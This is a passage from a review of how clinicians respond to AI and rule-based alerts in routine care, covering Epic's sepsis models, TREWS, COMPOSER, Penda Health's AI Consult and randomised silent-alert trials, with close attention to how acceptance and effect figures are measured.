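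The standard would be harder to apply to AI alerts. The rule behind the UCLA alert stayed the same, so a change in response had to come from changes in the doctors, their patients or their working conditions. A hospital may retrain a sepsis model or change its threshold, and the model's accuracy can drift as patients and treatments change. Doctors who respond less after such a change may have noticed that the alert is wrong more often. Clinicians can also change how often an alert fires, as at Penda Health, where red alerts became less common over time.

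Most studies of AI systems have been too short to separate these possibilities. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, sorted 67 papers on hospital systems by how long the system had been in use. Thirteen papers covered AI systems alone, and ten of those used data collected within a year of the system's introduction. Only three of the 13 concerned alerts, all for sepsis, and the latest of these used data collected between seven and twelve months after the alert was introduced.

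Even for rule-based systems, few researchers had followed clinicians over time. Only five of the 67 papers reported results from more than one period, and none of those five studies was designed to track change. The reviewers excluded 196 papers that did not report how long the system had been in use. Most of the review's conclusions about change therefore come from comparing different systems in different hospitals.

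With that limitation, the review offers some evidence that clinicians do not inevitably come to follow a familiar system without checking. Users rarely raised worries about inaccurate input data in the first six months, but did so more often later in the first year, as they came to understand the systems better. In studies done two to five years after introduction, clinicians often described weighing the advice against their own judgement and rejecting it when the two conflicted. Clinicians may not act as they report, however, and hospitals may have switched off the systems that people used badly. None of the two-to-five-year studies covered an AI system.

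## How clinicians have responded to AI alerts in routine care

All three studies of AI alerts in Newton and colleagues' review concerned sepsis, and some of the most detailed records of how clinicians respond to AI still come from sepsis models. Reported response rates range from 13% to 94%, but studies counted different actions as responses, such as acknowledging an alert, entering an opinion about the patient or pressing any button. Evidence on language-model alerts comes from Penda Health, where doctors who read clinicians' notes found fewer errors among those with AI Consult than among those without it. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much larger after managers began coaching clinicians on how they responded to the alerts.

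### Epic's sepsis models

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays (18%). The model caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%, or about seven false alerts for each true one.

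Many of the true alerts would have made little difference, because only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time. Clinicians who responded to every alert would have assessed 38 patients for each one who could have been treated sooner because of it.

These figures describe the model, not how clinicians responded to it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that the 2021 study left out stays in which clinicians could have received an alert. A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. That is close to the share of alerts that were true at Michigan, as probability matching would predict. But the match may be a coincidence, since the figures come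 from two different hospital systems, and the acknowledged alerts were not necessarily the true ones.

The second version of the sepsis model came out in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients and set each to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value was 13–26% for the second version and 7–14% for the first. Even with the second version, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

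The four health systems in that study switched to a model with more accurate alerts without changing anything else about how staff handled them. This is close to a test of whether clinicians override alerts out of habit or because they have learned that the alerts are unreliable. But Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and not clinicians' responses, so it is unknown whether those responses changed.

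### When the clinician suspects sepsis first

Researchers usually judge a sepsis model by whether it alerts before the patient meets a formal definition of sepsis. Such an alert may still arrive hours after the clinician has begun to act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three US medical centres read descriptions of patients drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the formal onset time.

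Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters for the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that the clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

The team then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

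| Scores included | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and the first order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The same model at the same hospital looks strong or useless depending on how late in a patient's care its alerts are still counted. The 2026 commentary presents 0.87 as the share of cases in which the model identified high-risk patients, but that share (the sensitivity) was 79%, including alerts that came after treatment had begun.

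One reason for the drop is that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic, the order raises the score, which triggers a sepsis alert. If the doctor then accepts the alert, the log records an agreement, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and the doctor's own order triggered the alert.

This circularity explains only part of the drop, because any model has less data early in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To allow for this, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its area under the curve fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that Epic's model relied partly on what clinicians had already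 done.

The second version performed better. When Wong and colleagues moved the time cut-off back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the area under the curve fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. For the cases the model caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician's first order, depending on the health system. But an order is a late sign of suspicion, and a nurse may have been worried about a patient for an hour before anyone ordered a test.

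### TREWS and the 89% figure

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is a machine-learning model for sepsis that Johns Hopkins introduced at five hospitals in and around Maryland from 2018. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that one hospital that adopted it had previously used a rule-based pop-up, which fired whenever a patient showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction. TREWS alerts are passive. An icon appears in the clinician's patient list, and clicking it opens a page that gives the reasons for the alert and lets the clinician record whether the patient has sepsis.

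Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* reported an "89 percent adoption rate" for TREWS, compared with about 10% for older tools. The 89% is the share of alerts after which a clinician entered any evaluation, including "no sepsis", so it is not the share that clinicians accepted.

Over two years, the TREWS sepsis alert system flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians evaluated 28,243 of the alerts. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644 cases, or 38% of the alerts they evaluated and 34% of all alerts. They rejected 56% of all alerts and left 11% unanswered. Counting unanswered alerts as overrides, as Ray and colleagues allowed, gives an override rate of 66%.

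Only about a quarter of the flagged patients met the researchers' definition of sepsis, so that rate is no sign of inattention. Clinicians also distinguished well between patients who met the definition and those who didn't. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who met it, and the published totals imply a rate of only about 25% for the others. This gap is much wider than the one for kidney alerts at Vanderbilt. It shows that clinicians who answered had usually thought about the patient, but not that the alert helped them reach the right answer. The definition also depends partly on what clinicians order when they suspect infection, so patients whose alerts they confirmed were more likely to meet it.

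Clinicians rejected 712 of 2,463 alerts (29%) for patients who had sepsis and later received a long course of antibiotics, counting only alerts answered within three hours. They were more likely to reject alerts in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable at the time, because an alert can arrive before the signs that would confirm it.

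The TREWS records also show that clinicians who had recently evaluated an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours, while clinicians in units that had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours were less likely to do so. The first finding may mean that practice makes the tool easier to use, or only that the clinicians who like it keep using it. The second is consistent with both overload and habituation.

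Suchi Saria, who led the research, also founded and runs Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### COMPOSER's nurses and its staff survey

Boussina and colleagues studied nurse alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. The model produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, so each nurse received about one every 18 days. The number is low partly because the model labels a patient "indeterminate" and sends no alert when the patient's data differ too much from its training cases. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version that passes uncertain scores to a language model, which evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis.

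The nurses left only 5.9% of these alerts unanswered, and their responses changed little over the five months of the study. But they received so few alerts that this was an easy test of whether clinicians keep responding. A nurse would have seen about five COMPOSER alerts in 90 days, whereas the UCLA doctors in the least exposed group received up to 125 alerts of various kinds.

The 5.9% is not an override rate either, because it leaves out the nurses who chose "No Infection Suspected". Those nurses rejected the alert as clearly as a doctor who overrides a drug warning. The most common answer, "Will Notify MD Immediately", is a promise to act, like "will monitor", and the log doesn't record whether the nurse spoke to the doctor or what the doctor thought.

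The hospitals also surveyed staff. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* reports 114 responses, including 76 from doctors and 34 from nurses. Seventy-seven percent had a positive or neutral view of the alert's usefulness. Staff with up to five years' experience found the alert more useful than their senior colleagues did and were more likely to expect sepsis after seeing it. They may have had more to learn from the alert, or they may have trusted it more readily. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not test whether their expectations were correct.

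The response rates for the three sepsis systems are not comparable, even though each can pass for a measure of acceptance:

| System | Action counted | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, one health system in 2023 | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |
| TREWS | Clinician entered any evaluation | 89% |
| TREWS | Clinician confirmed sepsis | 34% |
| COMPOSER | Nurse chose any response | 94% |
| COMPOSER | Nurse promised to notify a doctor | about 55% |

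### Why faster treatment after an alert proves little

Patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when clinicians rejected the alert or didn't answer in time, after adjustment for differences in the patients' condition. A doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis will treat sooner than one who has recorded the opposite, and would probably have done so without the software. The comparison therefore mostly shows that clinicians act on their beliefs, and it can't show whether the alert produced those beliefs.

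In the COMPOSER data, patients received antibiotics about seven hours sooner when the nurse chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" than when the nurse suspected no infection. Boussina and colleagues suggest this as a plausible way the alert could have saved lives. But patients whose nurse answered that treatment or tests were already under way got antibiotics almost as early, within an hour of the first group, and in those cases the alert had not started the process. Nurses can see which patients look seriously ill, and those patients get antibiotics quickly, so the seven-hour difference may not be due to the alert.

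Comparing patients before and after an alert system is introduced avoids the problem of comparing them by their clinicians' opinions, but it has other problems. After COMPOSER's introduction, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% before. The reported reduction of 1.9 percentage points is larger than that difference because a statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated reduction therefore depends on that predicted rise. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study had no comparison group from the same months.

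An alert can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. The usual definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so if alerts lead doctors to test and treat more patients with mild illness, the sepsis group grows and its death rate falls even if no one's outcome changes. In the COMPOSER study, the number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. The increase may only reflect the season, since the alert ran from December to April and patients were about as ill at the outset as those seen before it was introduced. Wong and colleagues raise a related concern about accuracy, which is that an alert that prompts a culture and antibiotics can help make its own prediction correct.

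All these difficulties arise because every eligible clinician in an uncontrolled deployment sees the alerts, so nobody knows what the same clinicians would have done for the same patients without them. Silent alerts, which are recorded but not shown to clinicians, provide that comparison, and Penda Health used them.

### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

The first version of AI Consult, in early 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends the notes so far to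 the language model. The model returns the colour, a reason and a suggested action.

At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. A check that runs too early flags missing information that the clinician has not yet had time to enter.

The thresholds between green, yellow and red are set by written instructions and examples in the prompt, the text that tells the language model what to do, rather than by numbers as in a sepsis model. Penda added examples so that missing vital signs would always produce a red response. It loosened the standard for the patient's history because early versions gave red responses when notes lacked details that were reasonable to ask about but that Penda's clinicians did not normally record.

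Testing also exposed a loop of red alerts. If a red pop-up about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was typing in the notes field, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes field and sent the unfinished notes to the model. The model rated them incomplete and returned another red response, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this so that acknowledging a pop-up no longer triggered a check. If the loop had reached the clinics, the log would have filled with ignored red alerts, and an analyst who saw only the log might have blamed the clinicians.

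The first design showed nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added a green tick for these cases so that clinicians could move on.

### The 2025 study at Penda

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in Nairobi. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. The main analysis starts on 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

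A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, its users made fewer errors of all four kinds:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These reductions are relative. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Patients did not report a clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call,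 and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. A later randomised trial also tested AI Consult.

Penda tracked how clinicians responded by measuring the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response on at least one topic was still red. At first, this share was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who could not, even though Penda's reviewers thought most of the red alerts were good.

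Penda then fixed delays in the software. Managers began coaching clinicians individually, colleagues at each clinic promoted the tool, and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was compatible with no effect, and 13% after the coaching began. The reduction grew from 6% to 16% for diagnostic errors and from 17% to 32% for history-taking errors. Only the reduction in testing errors did not grow, at 14% in the first month and 10% afterwards. The main results therefore reflect alerts combined with supervision, and a hospital that installed only the software might see results closer to those of the first month.

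Clinicians were also split in a way the average doesn't show, as Manzey and colleagues' students were. By the end, the most responsive tenth left no visits in red. Among the least responsive tenth, the rate first improved and then began to worsen, and the researchers suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

In the comparison group, where alerts were silent, 45–50% of visits started red, meaning that the model's first response on at least one topic was red, but only about 40% ended red. Some problems resolved although nobody had seen an alert, perhaps because the clinician had been about to deal with them. Researchers using a log without a comparison group would have counted these resolved problems as accepted alerts.

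The doctors on the panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final response on the diagnosis was red, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The colours were informative, but leaving a visit in red was not always a mistake, since the panel considered the diagnosis acceptable in more than half of those visits. The panel also found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended green for treatment, so a clinician who relied on the green tick would have missed many problems.

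During the first month, AI Consult produced several red alerts about an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died. Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and red alerts did not always appear on screen, so the investigators could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the warnings or never seen them.

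### Learning medicine or learning to satisfy the tool

Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it held steady in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. This would be the opposite of alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts as they see more of them.

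Alternatively, clinicians may have learned what to write. The model's responses and the doctors' ratings of the visits were based only on the notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end compared with 490. Errors fell most in history-taking, where it is hardest to distinguish what clinicians did from what they recorded. Penda also ranked clinicians by the colour of the model's final response, which gave them a reason to aim for a better colour whether or not care improved.

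The study contains one indirect test of whether clinicians were writing to suit a language model. If they were, language models' ratings would show more improvement than doctors' ratings. Two other OpenAI models rated the visits using the same form as the doctors, and their ratings showed 19–22% fewer treatment errors and 46% fewer history-taking errors, compared with 13% and 32% fewer in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have been writing to suit the model, and cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. But disagreement among the doctors could also explain the gap, because their kappas were only 0.22 to 0.29 and inconsistent ratings tend to make a real effect look smaller.

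Clinicians probably learned some medicine as well as how to write better notes, but how much of the improvement came from learning medicine is unknown. The share of visits that started red specifically for treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and the panel found fewer wrong medicines. Better notes cannot easily explain these results, because they concern treatment decisions. The two kinds of learning also overlap, since a clinician who has to record a child's temperature usually has to take it. Researchers could estimate the contribution of medical learning by sending trained actors to the clinics as patients and comparing what clinicians did with what they wrote.

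OpenAI made the model behind AI Consult, paid for the study, chose the doctors on the rating panel, and took part in the analysis and reporting. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much those interests could have affected the error counts. They are a weaker safeguard for the claim that clinicians learned, which depends largely on an OpenAI model's assessment of notes that clinicians wrote for it to read.

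## What randomised trials of alerts show

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients or clinicians get an alert, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck can be attributed to the alert. Trials have found that alerts can change what clinicians do, but often most of the actions that look like responses to an alert would have happened without it. Clear benefits to patients have been rare. The trials cover rule-based alerts about kidney injury and AI alerts about suicide risk, sepsis and the general care of patients at Penda Health. Very few trials can show whether clinicians' responses changed as the alerts were repeated.

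### How silent alerts provide a comparison

In a silent-alert trial, the software checks every patient with the same rule or model. When a patient meets the alert's criteria, the software randomly either shows the alert or only records it. Both groups therefore consist of patients who met the criteria, and researchers can see how often clinicians take the recommended action without seeing the alert.

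Suppose that clinicians treat 60% of flagged patients when the software shows the alert and 52% when it stays silent. A log of the alerts shown would suggest an acceptance rate of 60%. But clinicians would have treated 52 of every 100 patients anyway, so the alert accounts for only 8 percentage points:

(60 − 52) ÷ 60 ≈ 13%

The alert caused about 13% of the apparent acceptances, or one extra treated patient for every 12 or 13 alerts. The trial cannot show which patients those were.

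This calculation assumes that the alert deters no clinicians from treating, though it might, for example by mentioning a risk of the treatment. If it deterred clinicians from treating 5 patients in every 100, it must have prompted them to treat 13 others to leave a net gain of 8. Those 13 would make up 22% of the apparent acceptances, so the earlier figure of 13% is a minimum. The comparison also provides little evidence about why the other 40% of patients went untreated despite the alert.

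Trials can randomise patients or clinicians. If they randomise patients, the same doctor sees the alert for some patients but not others, and may apply what they learned from it to the patients without alerts. That makes the alert's effect look smaller. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although colleagues can still tell each other what they learned.

### The kidney-injury trial

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) used silent alerts at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. A rule-based alert fired when a patient's creatinine rose sharply. It popped up whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's chart, and it stopped for 48 hours once that person had agreed or disagreed that the patient had a kidney injury. It let clinicians add the injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of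 tests. The software randomised 6,030 patients between March 2018 and December 2019.

The last column of the table applies the calculation above to the trial's results, again assuming that the alert deterred nobody.

| Action | Alert shown | Alert silent | Share of actions due to the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% | 10% |
| Ordered a fluid drip | 38.4% | 34.8% | 9% |
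| Ordered a urine test | 17.0% | 14.9% | 12% |
| Measured creatinine again | 87.2% | 85.2% | 2% |
| Consulted a kidney specialist | 23.8% | 23.9% | None |

The largest difference was in recording the injury, but clinicians could do this from the alert itself, so that change alone would be weak evidence that they had thought about the patient. They also ordered more fluids, which were not among the orders linked to the alert. Some of them therefore seem to have acted on the information rather than just clicking the options in the alert.

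These changes did not improve patients' health overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those with silent ones had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 59 patients (15.6%) died in the visible-alert group, compared with 33 (8.6%) in the silent group. The relative risk of death was 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06), which is compatible with no effect.

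The alert may not have caused the extra deaths. The figures are based on only 92 deaths among 765 patients, and the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The relative risk fell to 1.58 when they adjusted for differences between the patients. But before the alert went live at either of the two hospitals with the extra deaths, they had already decided to test for differences between hospitals. The death rate in the silent group also matched those hospitals' rate from two years earlier, so an unusually low death rate in that group does not explain the difference.

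Wilson and colleagues looked for what caused the deaths, but extra fluids, drug changes, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts clinicians were receiving did not explain them. They suggest that the alert may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. Distraction could do harm even if everyone closed the alert unread, but clinicians would only have acted unnecessarily if they took the alert seriously. The hospitals had assumed an alert could do little harm, so they had not asked patients for consent.

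Other research on kidney-injury alerts has also found less favourable results in randomised trials than in non-randomised ones. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised trials, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three randomised trials found less benefit and, in some groups of patients, possible harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, which pools the results of such studies, concludes that the alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by 10%.

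More specific advice may work better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues' *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (2023) reports a trial of the Yale group's next alert, which flagged patients with a kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Clinicians stopped more of those drugs when they received the alert, and one subgroup of patients did better, according to Zoler's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022).

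### Interruptive and passive alerts about suicide risk

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of an AI alert at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the risk was at least 2%, the software randomly showed either a pop-up or a passive alert, a line in the patient summary reading "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over the line opened the same window as the pop-up. Over six months, 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) met the threshold.

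Clinicians chose to assess the patient's suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up (42%) and 12 of 307 with the passive alert (4%). The trial measured this choice by what clinicians clicked in the alert window. Clinicians in the passive group had to find and open that window first, so the 4% partly reflects how few of them opened it.

The difference between the groups is smaller in the patients' notes. Clinicians in the pop-up group chose to assess the patient 121 times, but the notes contain an assessment for only 63 of those decisions, compared with 11 of 12 in the passive group. That is 22% and 4% of all visits, so the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 18. In the other 58 cases in the pop-up group, clinicians may have talked to the patient without writing it down, or clicked the option to close the window. An analyst using only the alert log would have estimated the pop-up's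 effect at about twice the size that the notes support.

The trial had no group in which the alert was hidden, so it can't show how many of these patients clinicians would have assessed without it. As a rough substitute, Walsh and colleagues searched the notes of similar patients from the same months a year earlier and found an assessment in 8% of visits. The rate with the passive alert was lower. It seems unlikely that the alert reduced assessments, and a likelier explanation is that the trial's figures include only assessments that followed a click in the alert, while the earlier figure includes any assessment in the notes.

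Nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt in the following 30 days. The patients' average predicted risk was a little over 3%, or about 19 attempts among 561 people. The model may have greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics, or attempts may have gone unrecorded. If the risk was much lower than predicted, clinicians who closed the pop-up without assessing the patient were more justified than their patients' scores suggested.

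### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Some randomised trials of sepsis alerts have found that patients were treated faster when clinicians received alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of a machine-learning alert at a Thai hospital. Among patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour in the alert group, compared with 60.1% in the comparison group. These results are close to those in the worked example, and the alert would account for about 12% of the prompt treatments in its group. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter in the alert group, at 46 minutes compared with 50.

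The same review describes a trial with 598 emergency patients in which an early-warning flag also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients had about 1.5 more days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days. But the pharmacist's involvement may explain these improvements, since clinicians can dismiss a flag more easily than a person whose job includes following up on late antibiotics.

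Another trial found almost no effect. Scott and colleagues tested an alert driven by two models that predicted septic shock, as summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the alert but chance decides the order. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not clinicians could see the alert. Someone who looked only at the period with visible alerts could have mistaken this for clinicians following 39% of them.

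Researchers can sometimes estimate an alert's effect without randomising anyone. Gallo and colleagues, in the same summary, compared patients whose deterioration scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be almost equally ill, but only the first group triggers the alert. The alert was associated with a 10.4-point reduction in the need for more intensive care. It also called a nurse and a doctor to a short meeting about the patient, so the result reflects the alert and the meeting together. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

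Non-randomised studies have reported much larger benefits from sepsis alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* combined 36 studies, 30 of them non-randomised, and estimated that alerts reduced deaths by 29% overall and that machine-learning alerts reduced them by 44%. Only one of the 22 studies in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* was a randomised trial.

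*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials. It covered 28 trials of systems that monitor patients for sepsis or other deterioration, six of which could be used in the main analysis of deaths. The odds of death with alerts from prediction models were 1.22 times those with standard care, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.61 to 2.31, so the alerts could have prevented many deaths or caused many. For rule-based alerts, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30). The reviewers had very low confidence in all of these estimates. The interval for prediction models excludes a 44% reduction in deaths but not a smaller one.

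### The AI Consult trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial of AI Consult, the Penda Health tool that checks clinicians' notes and returns a green, yellow or red response. Of the 103 clinical officers randomised, 52 had the tool and 51 did not. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

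The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the reported problems without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with no effect.

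The adjusted result is in the opposite direction to the raw percentages, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics with more patients in the AI Consult group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimates within individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of 16 clinics.

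Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for an alert. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), one of the researchers says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

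The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. As in the earlier Penda study, clinicians may have improved their care, their notes or both. The trial found no clear change in how often they prescribed the right antibiotics to patients with a fever, or how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure, although some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the language model. This suggests that some prescriptions changed, but the researchers added this analysis after the trial.

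Several features of the trial could have hidden part of the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have recently used AI Consult and remembered what they learned. A configuration error also briefly gave some clinicians in that group access to the tool. The researchers added no incentives to use it, whereas the largest improvements in the earlier study came after managers began coaching.

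### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel of doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which flag the most serious concerns. They rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, a combined 91.8%. They were neutral about the advice in 40 cases and considered it unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The acceptance rate was 76.8% if partly following the advice counts as acceptance, and 19.5% if it doesn't.

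The panel judged the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases (28.4%). It would be easy to assume that the other 716 were mostly clinicians who ignored good advice, but the totals rule this out. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 768 cases. Even if all 284 justified decisions were among them, at least 768 − 284 = 484 of those clinicians made a decision that the panel considered unjustified. The trial's full breakdown puts the number at 502:

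| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

Nearly all of the 502 had followed the advice only partly. The panel approved of 92% of decisions to follow it fully, but only 15% of those to follow it partly and 8% of those to reject it.

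These judgements seem to depend mostly on whether the advice was good. Of the 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, the panel had rated the advice safe in 180 and considered the response justified in 180. Of the 232 rejections, the advice was neutral or unsafe in 26, and the panel considered 18 justified. The 28.4% figure therefore largely measures how rarely clinicians did everything that sound advice recommended, and it doesn't mean that the other 71.6% harmed a patient.

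The panel may also have been too strict because it worked from written records, which may not show, for example, that a clinician ordered only two of three suggested tests because the patient could not pay for the third. Safe advice also isn't always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations were seldom wrong but helpful about half the time.

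The 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations give a limited test of whether clinicians could tell good advice from bad. Clinicians rejected 17 of them (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%), so they distinguished between the two to some extent. But they fully followed 9 of the 42 (21%), about the same share as for safe advice (20%), and partly followed another 16. It is unknown whether they would have made the same decisions in those 25 cases without the advice.

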